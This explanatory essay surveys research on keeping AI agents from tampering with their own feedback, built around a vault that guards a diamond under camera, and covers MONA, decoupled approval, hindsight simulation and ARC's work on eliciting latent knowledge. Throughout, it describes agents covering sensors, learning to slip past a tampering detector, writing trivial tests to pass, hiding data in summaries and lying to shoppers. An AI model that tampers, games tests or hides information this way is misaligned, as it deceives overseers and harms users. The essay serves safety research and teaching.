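The lenient threshold gives the vault a reason to stay ignorant, while the strict one gives it a reason to investigate. Everitt and colleagues likewise suggest that rewarding an agent only when it is clear that it has done the task can encourage it to produce revealing evidence.

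### Calculating as if the camera were untouched

Freezing a judge means scoring plans as if the agent couldn't change the judge's dispositions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply the same treatment to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to specify a reward for and where deliberate interference can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

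The designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out what the delicate part would be like if the agent took it. They then score every other action using that value for the delicate part, while everything else responds normally. If the delicate part is the observation function, the judge rates

$$O(S_a;\Theta^{O}_{\bar a})$$

for action $a$. This is the outcome that $a$ really produces, seen through the camera as the default action would have left it. The calculation removes the arrow from action to observation function but keeps the one from action to outcome, so the evidence still depends on the agent's work. If the vault covers the lens, the judge rates what a clear lens would have shown, and approves 30 percent of the time. Guarding the diamond still earns 80 percent.

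Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so the short way appears to earn nothing and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

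This flexibility can cause trouble with cameras. Suppose a poster of a diamond accidentally falls across the lens. If the calculation holds the lens in that condition, every plan appears to produce a diamond, and the vault has no reason to guard the real one. The default for a camera should therefore be a clear lens, whatever its current condition.

The main difficulty is that no camera records $O(S_a;\Theta^{O}_{\bar a})$, the image a clear lens would have shown. Working it out requires knowing what is behind the poster, which is what the owners wanted the camera to show them. In a simulation, the designers know the full state of the room and can compute the image. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that outside a simulation, experiments can't in general identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. The method is therefore easiest to use in simulated training,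 and what the agent learns there then has to transfer to the real vault.

The designers also have to know everything that belongs to the observation function. If they list only the lens, the vault can still put a fake diamond on the pedestal, because the fake looks just as good through a clear lens. The list also has to include the lights, the cable and the computer that stores the images.

An agent with no reason to change something may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that it withstands unmotivated interference. They tested the method in a simulation of an article recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Training with a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and did no meaningful harm to accuracy. Even random recommendations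 caused some drift. Similarly, if the best way to guard the diamond happened to leave a crane parked in front of the camera, the AI running the vault would have no reason to avoid it.

### Rating actions the agent may not take

Evidence that an action produces can't mislead a judge who rates the action before seeing its effects. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed an early version of this approach in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their judge's rating, called approval, already takes an action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent can be short-sighted and choose the action with the highest expected approval.

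At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the judge to rate the other, and trains only on that rating. Suppose the judge's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pushing over the feedback device, but pushing it over adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. An agent that instead asks about the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push.

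Suppose the agent chooses between working and pushing with equal probability, then asks about an action drawn independently of that choice. Working is rated 1 or 11, depending on what the agent just did, and averages 6. Pushing is rated 0 or 10 and averages 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working stays ahead by 1, as it should.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D simulation where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the same room encodes the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving a block. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how much true reward it earned.

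| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Both approval methods use policy gradients. Short-sighted training on approval accounts for most of the improvement, and decoupling reduces tampering to the level of an agent that gains nothing from it. These results are averages over only two training runs, and the simulated judge was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was better than a person's would be.

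The second row shows that training an agent against a detector can teach it to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues' detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46 percent of episodes.

Decoupling works in theory if tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own ratings. In the example, if pushing added 10 only to answers about pushing, those answers would average 5 while answers about working would always be 1, so the agent would learn to push.

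In the vault, the judge would rate a proposal to cover the lens whether or not the system carried it out. A judge who understood the proposal would see that it leaves the diamond unguarded. The SmartVault's judge also rates plans before the system carries them out, but it still prefers covering the lens with a picture because it looks at a forecast of the camera image. Rating a plan early helps only if the judge rates the plan itself and not the evidence the plan is expected to produce.

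### MONA and the blocked camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a similar method for tasks with many steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest total of present and expected future rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximize only

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward in state $s$ and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer does the long-term thinking, and must not base the estimate on what the action turned out to cause.

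In the causal influence diagram, MONA removes the paths from the present action to all later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by covering a lens now to get better verdicts later.

Camera Dropbox is a grid world that tests for sensor tampering. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and be rewarded for each. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

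The agent that optimized one step at a time did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The agent then needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it could do so at some horizon without blocking the camera. The experiment shows that a short horizon removes the reason to tamper, but not that people could provide the approval, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly.

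The MONA paper also tests the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote the tests for its own code. The model received one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that it never saw. With MONA, the rewards were the same, but the model had no incentive to write easy tests so that its code would pass in the next step. Its measured reward was lower than with ordinary training, but its code was better. The setup is artificial, partly because the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

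MONA doesn't help if the agent can cheat in a single step. In the coding task, the agent could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. An agent can also talk its overseer into approving a bad step. If the vault explained that a screen would keep dust off the lens, the overseer might approve the screen. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions but acknowledge that this makes such cheating more likely. They advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

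### The limits of the judge's foresight

A MONA agent can learn only strategies that its overseer recognizes as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

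Suppose the best guarding plan that the vault's owners can understand keeps the diamond safe 60 percent of the time, and the best plan of all keeps it safe 80 percent of the time. MONA would raise the diamond's chance of staying safe from 30 to 60 percent if the vault could cover the lens, but would lower it from 80 to 60 percent if the vault couldn't. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended trying closer monitoring first. They intended MONA for future systems whose cheating people can't detect.

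This cost may also keep developers from adopting it. In their SmartVault report, Christiano and colleagues point out that people could avoid the problem by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. But they worry that such systems may be so effective that someone builds them anyway.

A designer might try to improve the overseer's foresight by letting it see outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that handled loan applications. The model first summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the summary. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. When they then based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading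 the summary, the model encoded nationality again.

An overseer could also rely on a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders may notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning that the method is unintended. A market on whether the vault's camera will show a diamond would have the same flaw, because well-informed traders would put the chance at 99 percent when the lens is covered.

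A MONA agent may still tamper for reasons that its training didn't create. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, and they cite an essay by Richard Ngo, who warned that a model trained one step at a time can still learn to plan ahead.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid world but replaces its exact approval with learned classifiers, to test whether the protection holds under imperfect oversight. The test is relevant to a modeled human judge, which is also a learned approximation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for addressing deception by language-model agents, although MONA's original experiments with language models had only two steps per task.

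### Simulated consequences

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and show the rater what happens next. They argue that a rater who must predict the outcome is easy to mislead, because the agent's answer influences the prediction. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a second model simulates what the user does with the answer and how it turns out, and the rater sees this before scoring the answer.

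The simulator can work without seeing the agent's description of the options, so that description doesn't affect the evidence about the outcome. The simulator may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the agent tells the user, so the agent has no incentive to distort its description to influence them.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, acted as the shopper, the simulator and the rater. When the rater scored conversations immediately, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose during training while the true value to shoppers fell below zero.

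Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a chatbot. Each person rated the service, learned whether the product they bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
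| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide, since people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The results are good evidence that hindsight discourages false advice. But the chatbot could only talk, not change the products or the table of features.

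An agent that can act is harder to judge this way. If the vault's simulator forecasts only camera images, a picture placed over the lens looks as good in hindsight as in advance. If it simulates the owners opening the vault in the morning, the rater learns that the pedestal is empty. A fake diamond might go unnoticed until a simulated jeweler examines it. The simulator therefore has to represent both the diamond and the camera's view, and run until a missing or fake diamond would be discovered.

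Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of hindsight riskier than foresight for future superhuman systems, because outcome-dependent feedback can bring back multi-step cheating, as it did in the loan experiment. They would rather keep the overseer's foresight and counter misleading answers in other ways. Simulated hindsight helps against an agent that misleads its rater in a single answer, whereas MONA helps against one that takes early steps to corrupt later evidence.

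### More sensors and a human inspector

Owners can also keep the same training method and give the judge more evidence. The agent has to fake each added piece separately, though no arrow is removed. Suppose the judge approves only if every sensor confirms that the diamond is there. The vault can fool each sensor 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each sensor gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time after honest work.

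| Number of sensors | Approval for faking | Approval for guarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 76% |
| 5 | 59% | 62% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% |

With five or more sensors, guarding scores better, even though each sensor alone is easy to fool. But as sensors are added, false alarms make the judge reject more honest work. The calculation also depends on the sensors failing independently. If they all report through one computer, the vault can fool them all at once by replacing the feed, so adding more sensors doesn't help.

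The owners could also send an inspector on random nights to check the pedestal. If the inspector visits with probability $p$ and the judge accepts the report, the picture wins approval with probability $0.99(1-p)+0.30p$. This is below the 80 percent approval probability for guarding the diamond once $p$ exceeds about 28 percent. The vault must not know the schedule, or it could guard the diamond only on inspection nights.

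In Christiano and colleagues' worst case, the vault forges the inspector's report, probably with help from other AI systems. If it could do this on half of the inspection nights, the owners would need to inspect on about 55 percent of all nights. If it could do this on more than about 72 percent of inspection nights, even nightly inspections wouldn't be enough. Inspections are therefore a strong defense against a system that can cover a lens but can't overpower or impersonate a person.

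The table compares the designs. In the vault column, "passes" means that guarding scores better than covering the lens.

| Design | Effect on the diagram | Main assumptions | Result in the vault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-based reward | Adds arrows from actions to the verdict | The judge can recognize tampering in the record | Passes if the judge spots the command that covers the lens | Designers have to anticipate the tricks |
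| Belief-based reward | Removes evidence → verdict | The evidence sometimes reveals the truth, and the judge can read the agent's beliefs | Passes if the vault's model keeps track of the diamond | Someone has to decode the beliefs |
| Path-specific objective | Removes action → observation function from the calculation | Designers know what belongs to the observation function and what an untouched camera would show | Passes, but a fake diamond can still win if the list omits it | Requires a detailed simulation, and harmful side effects remain possible |
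| Decoupled approval | Removes the path from an action to its own rating | Approval is accurate, and tampering shifts all ratings equally | Passes if the judge understands the plan and doesn't rely on a forecast image | The judge has to evaluate actions that nobody carries out |
| MONA | Removes the paths from an action to later verdicts | Cheating takes more than one step, and approval doesn't depend on outcomes | Passes unless the judge approves the screen itself | The agent loses good strategies that the judge can't foresee |
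| Simulated hindsight | Removes the agent's words → evidence about the outcome | The simulator represents the outcome, and the agent can't influence it | Passes if the simulation shows the pedestal and not just the camera's view | Requires a good simulator |
| More sensors | Adds evidence | The agent can't fool all the sensors at once | Passes with five sensors in the example | False alarms cause the judge to reject honest work |
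| Human inspector | Adds evidence | The inspector can work freely and unpredictably | Passes with visits on more than 28% of nights | Labor, and possible danger to the inspector |

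## Asking the system what it knows

Each sensor the owners add gives the vault another reading to fake. But the vault also contains a model that predicts the faking, and a judge who could query that model might not need more sensors. The vault's search picks the screen because its predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will then show a diamond. If the predictor's computation left out the screen, it would forecast what a clear lens would show and would often be wrong, so the computation must contain information about the screen.

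Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such information out of a system "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The judge would ask the system whether the camera shows what is in the room. A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the judge couldn't understand how the tampering works. Belief-based rewards also depend on ELK.

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define "knowing", but they list signs that together make a convincing case that a model knows something. The question should be about something concrete, such as whether a camera is working. The model should be able to predict how people talk about cameras, so that vocabulary isn't the obstacle. Some feature of its computation should track the fact and explain why its predictions are accurate. A question about the screen easily meets these conditions. A question about the diamond is harder, because the predictor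 may not need to represent the diamond if the screen stays up forever.

In a solution, the model that answers questions must also run about as fast as the original, do the same job about as well and take a similar amount of computation to train. Otherwise developers would have a reason to use the original instead.

### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, so it can use everything the predictor has computed. The simplest way to train it is on people's answers to questions about situations they fully understand. For example, a weak AI could run the vault and sometimes tamper with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

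To see what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph like the causal diagrams above, but without decisions or rewards. Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known and calculating probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The people's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

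Two very different reporters could come out of the training:

- The *direct translator* uses the probabilities that the predictor has calculated for its own nodes and converts them into human concepts. To locate the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and checks which human description covers that point.
- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the video from the predictor. It then does the inference in the people's net and gives the answer that a person would reach after seeing that video.

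Suppose the vault covers the lens with a flawless screen. A person who can't follow the plan thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the diamond will be lost, and that a screen would hide 1 percent of losses. They therefore expect to see an image of a diamond with probability $0.9+0.1\times0.01=0.901$. After seeing one, they are $0.9/0.901$, or 99.9 percent, sure that the diamond is safe, and the human simulator reports this figure. The predictor has computed that the screen goes up and the diamond is unguarded, so the direct translator reports 30 percent.

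| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label people give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault guards the diamond in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A weak AI fumbles with a screen, and the camera shows the theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A strong AI puts up a flawless screen, and a thief takes the diamond | Gone | Safe | None, because people would get it wrong |

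Only the first three rows can appear in the training data. Both reporters get all of those examples right, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if a trick fools the labeler in five of 1,000 cases, the direct translator is marked wrong on those five and the human simulator on none.

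Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets. They use the simpler case because it would be odd for a training method that works on real networks to fail on Bayes nets, and they doubt that messiness makes honesty easier to train. They develop their ideas as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it produces a bad reporter. One such world defeats the proposal, even if that world is unlikely, so the counterexamples below show only that a method could fail.

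### Labels from people who know more

The human simulator imitates whoever labels the videos, so the builder can look for a labeler who knows more than an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

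The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels because the operator's trick also came from human ideas. But it would still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder can then try to extend what humans know. AI assistants could speed up research, and the operator could use the new knowledge to devise tricks and label them. Proposals for keeping such assistants honest generally break a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that this works. They object that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, may give the network some knowledge using much less computation than any process that leaves people understanding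 it. They compare training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. If the explaining system takes far more computation, people will run out of computing power before they understand everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within that limit would then miss some tampering.

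Imitative generalization, a more speculative idea, has a computer use the same kind of search to find the change to people's model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. The people adopt the changed model, use it to operate the vault and label the results. In the worst case, though, the best model has no node for "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict the video extremely well without being able to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

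Christiano and colleagues call this last difficulty ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world. They compare the problem to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who simulate it. If people found the parts of the code that correspond to tables and chairs, the match might be obvious to them, but nobody has specified how people would recognize a correct match for any model they might receive. Without such a specification, a search for a reporter could again end with the human simulator. In 2021 they couldn't say whether this problem made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

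### Sensors the predictor never trained on

The owners could also install extra cameras, microphones or seismographs that the predictor never learns to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the data. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to this idea and several like it, from John Maxwell and others, by describing a better human simulator that could predict the readings of all the sensors and then work out what a person who saw them would conclude. This needn't take much more computation. The AI might notice the extra sensors or infer their positions from the owners' past behavior, and if it wasn't sure that a sensor existed, it could include a predicted reading anyway.

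Someone could instead place sensors at random and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The owners could then ask the model about thousands of sensors they never installed. But every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor. If the model can detect that no sensor fits a new description, it may predict whatever the dataset would contain if someone had typed in something strange, rather than what the sensor would have shown. Some tampering might also escape detection by any sensor. The document imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with copies and, if someone cracks an egg, imitate the sound and produce a yolk.

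Another suggestion is to have an AI design an experiment afterwards that would expose a fake, such as an x-ray of the room. But an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors and create "evidence" of a problem in a normal vault. The owners might therefore count only short experiments as evidence, on the assumption that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than starting from scratch. The document's counterexample is an AI that spends $10N+100$ steps on tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps to carry out and 10 to expose, so the test works. After 3,100 steps of tampering, exposure takes 300 steps, which is longer than a fresh attempt, so the heavily tampered vault would look no more suspicious than an untouched one.

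People might also recognize secret tampering because it resembles tampering they can see, as when the screen shows something slightly wrong. This only works if small changes to a secret plan produce visible failures. An AI could prevent that by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installing a device that cuts its power if its actions don't match the hash. Any change to the plan would then lead to no tampering instead of visible tampering.

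The claim is only that these failures are possible, and there is a good argument that held-out sensors would often work. The vault gains nothing by fooling a sensor that doesn't affect its score, so if fooling it takes any effort, the search will favor plans that leave the sensor alone. The owners may not need a reporter, because they can compare the forecasts for the scored camera and the hidden one and stop the vault if the two disagree.

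How often a hidden camera reveals tampering depends on which method of tampering is easiest. A photograph taped over one camera's lens doesn't fool the hidden camera, but a counterfeit diamond fools both. If twenty cameras count toward the score and the hidden one doesn't, making a counterfeit may be easier than taping up twenty photographs. A human thief has a reason to fool every camera, while the vault system only has a reason to fool those that count toward its score.

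The check also becomes less reliable if the owners keep redesigning the vault until it passes. Suppose that of 100 possible designs, 10 are honest, 80 cheat in ways the hidden camera catches, and 10 cheat in ways it misses. Half of the 20 designs that pass are honest. If the owners adjust the 80 that fail, and 40 of them then fool the hidden camera too, only 10 of the 60 passing designs are honest, or 17 percent.

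Some critics have asked whether people could keep adding sensors later, until tampering with all of them is harder than doing the work honestly. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues want, since their plan also leaves hard questions to people in the future. But adding sensors later only works if there are real, unmanipulated people to add them. If an AI system controls much more than a vault, the cameras might show people discussing what to check next when no such people exist. Ruling this out already requires knowing whether the sensors have been tampered with. The dispute is partly over which case to work on, and the Alignment Research Center says it is generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent the tampering.

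### Penalties that favor the honest reporter

The builder can also keep the same training data and add a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalizes some property of the reporter. If the two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training will produce the one with the lower penalty.

**Complexity.** The human simulator must contain a whole human model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and the simulator's size is fixed. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters and the translator takes one parameter for every thousand nodes in the predictor's net. A complexity penalty then favors the simulator once the predictor has more than 10 billion nodes. Christiano and colleagues think a dictionary could grow this way if the predictor described people in terms of molecules, then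 atoms, then fields.

The simulator needs more computation than the direct translator because it has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. This difference helps only if the training questions require hard inference. Reading an encrypted message would be hard enough, but the direct translator couldn't do it either. Christiano and colleagues find this approach more promising than the earlier ones and leave open whether a clever dataset could make it work.

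The simulator needs the complete video, which the predictor calculates last, while the translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has calculated that it happens. A penalty on using late results should therefore favor the translator. But sometimes the predictor can calculate what people will believe before it can calculate what is true. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and only later decides whether to take the real one. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to see nothing wrong. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes before the translator.

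A translator made for one predictor produces gibberish with another. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, a comparison that means nothing in a different net. The simulator needs only the plan and the video, so it works with any predictor, and training could penalize it for that. But a modified simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. The check can be simple if the predictor has a short description, as a net built from a few physical laws would.

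People could check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across situations. If two plans and their videos are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. The breaker responds with a reporter that gives whatever answers would pass the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

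Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent, though his co-authors had different views.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal got past all the counterexamples listed so far, not that the judges thought it solved the problem. The judges found a new counterexample for each main family of winning proposals.

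Several people suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce the same video but only one has a real diamond, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, but the direct translator can answer differently. The counterexample is a reporter that randomizes. It works out what a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one possibility. If the video leaves a person 70 percent sure that the diamond is real, the reporter answers "real" for about 70 percent of internal states and "fake" for the rest, regardless of whether the diamond is real.

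A natural fix is to reward only variation that helps another AI, for instance by having a second model reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. The reporter could then hide a code in its answers. Answers to twenty yes-or-no questions on which people have no firm opinion can carry $2^{20}$, about a million, different messages. Contestants tried to prevent this by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The judges replied that some facts remain loosely connected to everything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and a reporter could encode the message in its claims about those facts. The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so they awarded prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by making it.

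Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. Imagine a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. Suppose the tenth screen, which takes about two milliseconds, is the first to go up entirely between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then abruptly answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports a theft every time. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" hardly alters its internal state but reverses a fact about the world, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers jump.

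Other winning and losing ideas met similar replies:

| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reporter use only a few of the predictor's internal values | The simulator needs the whole video | A few values may reveal what people will believe before they reveal the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compression may discard what is needed to guess people's beliefs | The most efficient compression may describe the world as people would imagine it |
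| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | The translator's other answers should change sensibly | A reporter can detect the edit and simulate a person who imagines the change |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Staying honest takes only small updates | The predictor may add a new way of predicting, for which simulation is simpler |
| Label data in simulated worlds | The designers know the truth there | Honesty in simulation may not transfer to the real world |

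### What a better judge can learn from the answers

Replacing the modeled human judge with a more accurate one doesn't help if it questions a human simulator. The simulator computes its answer $q$ from the plan $a$ and the predicted evidence $o$, so the answer adds no information about whether the diamond is safe ($D$):

$$P(D\mid a,o,q)=P(D\mid a,o)\qquad\text{if } q=g(a,o).$$

It may still save the judge some thinking, and a person who overlooked a clue could benefit from that. But against a trick that no person would notice, the judge only hears its own mistake repeated. The approval rates from the vault example show the difference:

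| Reporter and judge | Guard the diamond | Cover the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator, judge that errs at random 10% of the time | 74% | 89% |
| Human simulator, perfect model of a human | 80% | 99% |
| Direct translator, perfect model of a human | 80% | 30% at most |

The more accurate judge rates covering the lens higher because it reproduces people's misplaced confidence more faithfully. In the last row, approval can't exceed the chance that the unguarded diamond survives, and it falls to zero if the judge rejects any plan that tampers with the camera.

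Like a judge that sometimes notices the picture, a reporter that is only sometimes honest could still deter faking, provided it is honest about the plans the search selects.

### What narrow answers would secure

Christiano and colleagues call their limited standard narrow elicitation. It requires the AI to answer only questions that people already understand. People who explained flu by "miasma", or bad air, wouldn't expect the AI to teach them about viruses. If ten guests fell ill after a party, "miasma was present" would be an acceptable answer if they had caught flu there, because something real corresponds to what people mean by it, but not if a poisoner had picked them from the guest list.

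They think there is a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. An AI can't answer "how good is this future?" narrowly, but a person can compare possible versions of themselves a day from now. One version might have missed a meal, and another might have stayed safe and learned something. If the AI answers such plain questions honestly, the person can choose which future self, or other person, they would trust to decide next. That person chooses another, and so on, until someone wise enough to judge the distant future picks the action. In practice, the AI would have to predict most of these choices.

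The plan assumes that an AI can easily keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources, that it can predict what people would say, and that those people are basically reasonable. Small errors at each step could add up, although Christiano and colleagues point out that people already take this risk from one day to the next. Even a perfect reward signal doesn't determine what a trained system will do. It might behave well during training because that serves some other goal, and then pursue that goal after deployment.

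### Research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, drops the search for a translator and proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Researchers would take cases without tampering and find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's own computation, for why it forecasts a steady image of a diamond. Normally, the image is steady because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. The researchers would then test whether that explanation also accounts for a new forecast. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber matched the fake to the original, so the explanation fails, even if the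 fake is an exact copy down to the last atom.

This would avoid having to find the predictor's concept of a diamond, but it requires a precise notion of "explanation", which the researchers didn't have. In 2025 they turned to a more concrete goal, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, of estimating how often a network does something by analyzing its structure, more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one catastrophe, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million runs in total.

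In the alignment scheme that motivates this work, a detector decides whether an output is catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and mostly leaves that problem out of scope. The vault example has the same problem, since better estimates of how often a detector raises an alarm don't show whether the detector is right. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights, which are still very different from a trained predictor.

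*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which an Alignment Research Center researcher wrote by June 2026, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the author can't say how it would work. In *Returning to ARC*, published that summer, the center's new executive director gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what is observed, but says the center hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

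*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a doubt that also applies to the vault, which is whether an explanation of a model's good performance, being limited in length, would include a hidden scheme that may contribute nothing to that performance. The method would have to include the scheme while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to the center replied that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

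Other groups have worked on parts of the problem that are easier to measure. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of ways to elicit honesty and detect lies in models made to be dishonest. In 2026, it chose failures with public benchmarks, such as deception, for its work on automating alignment research. It contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, including eliciting latent knowledge.

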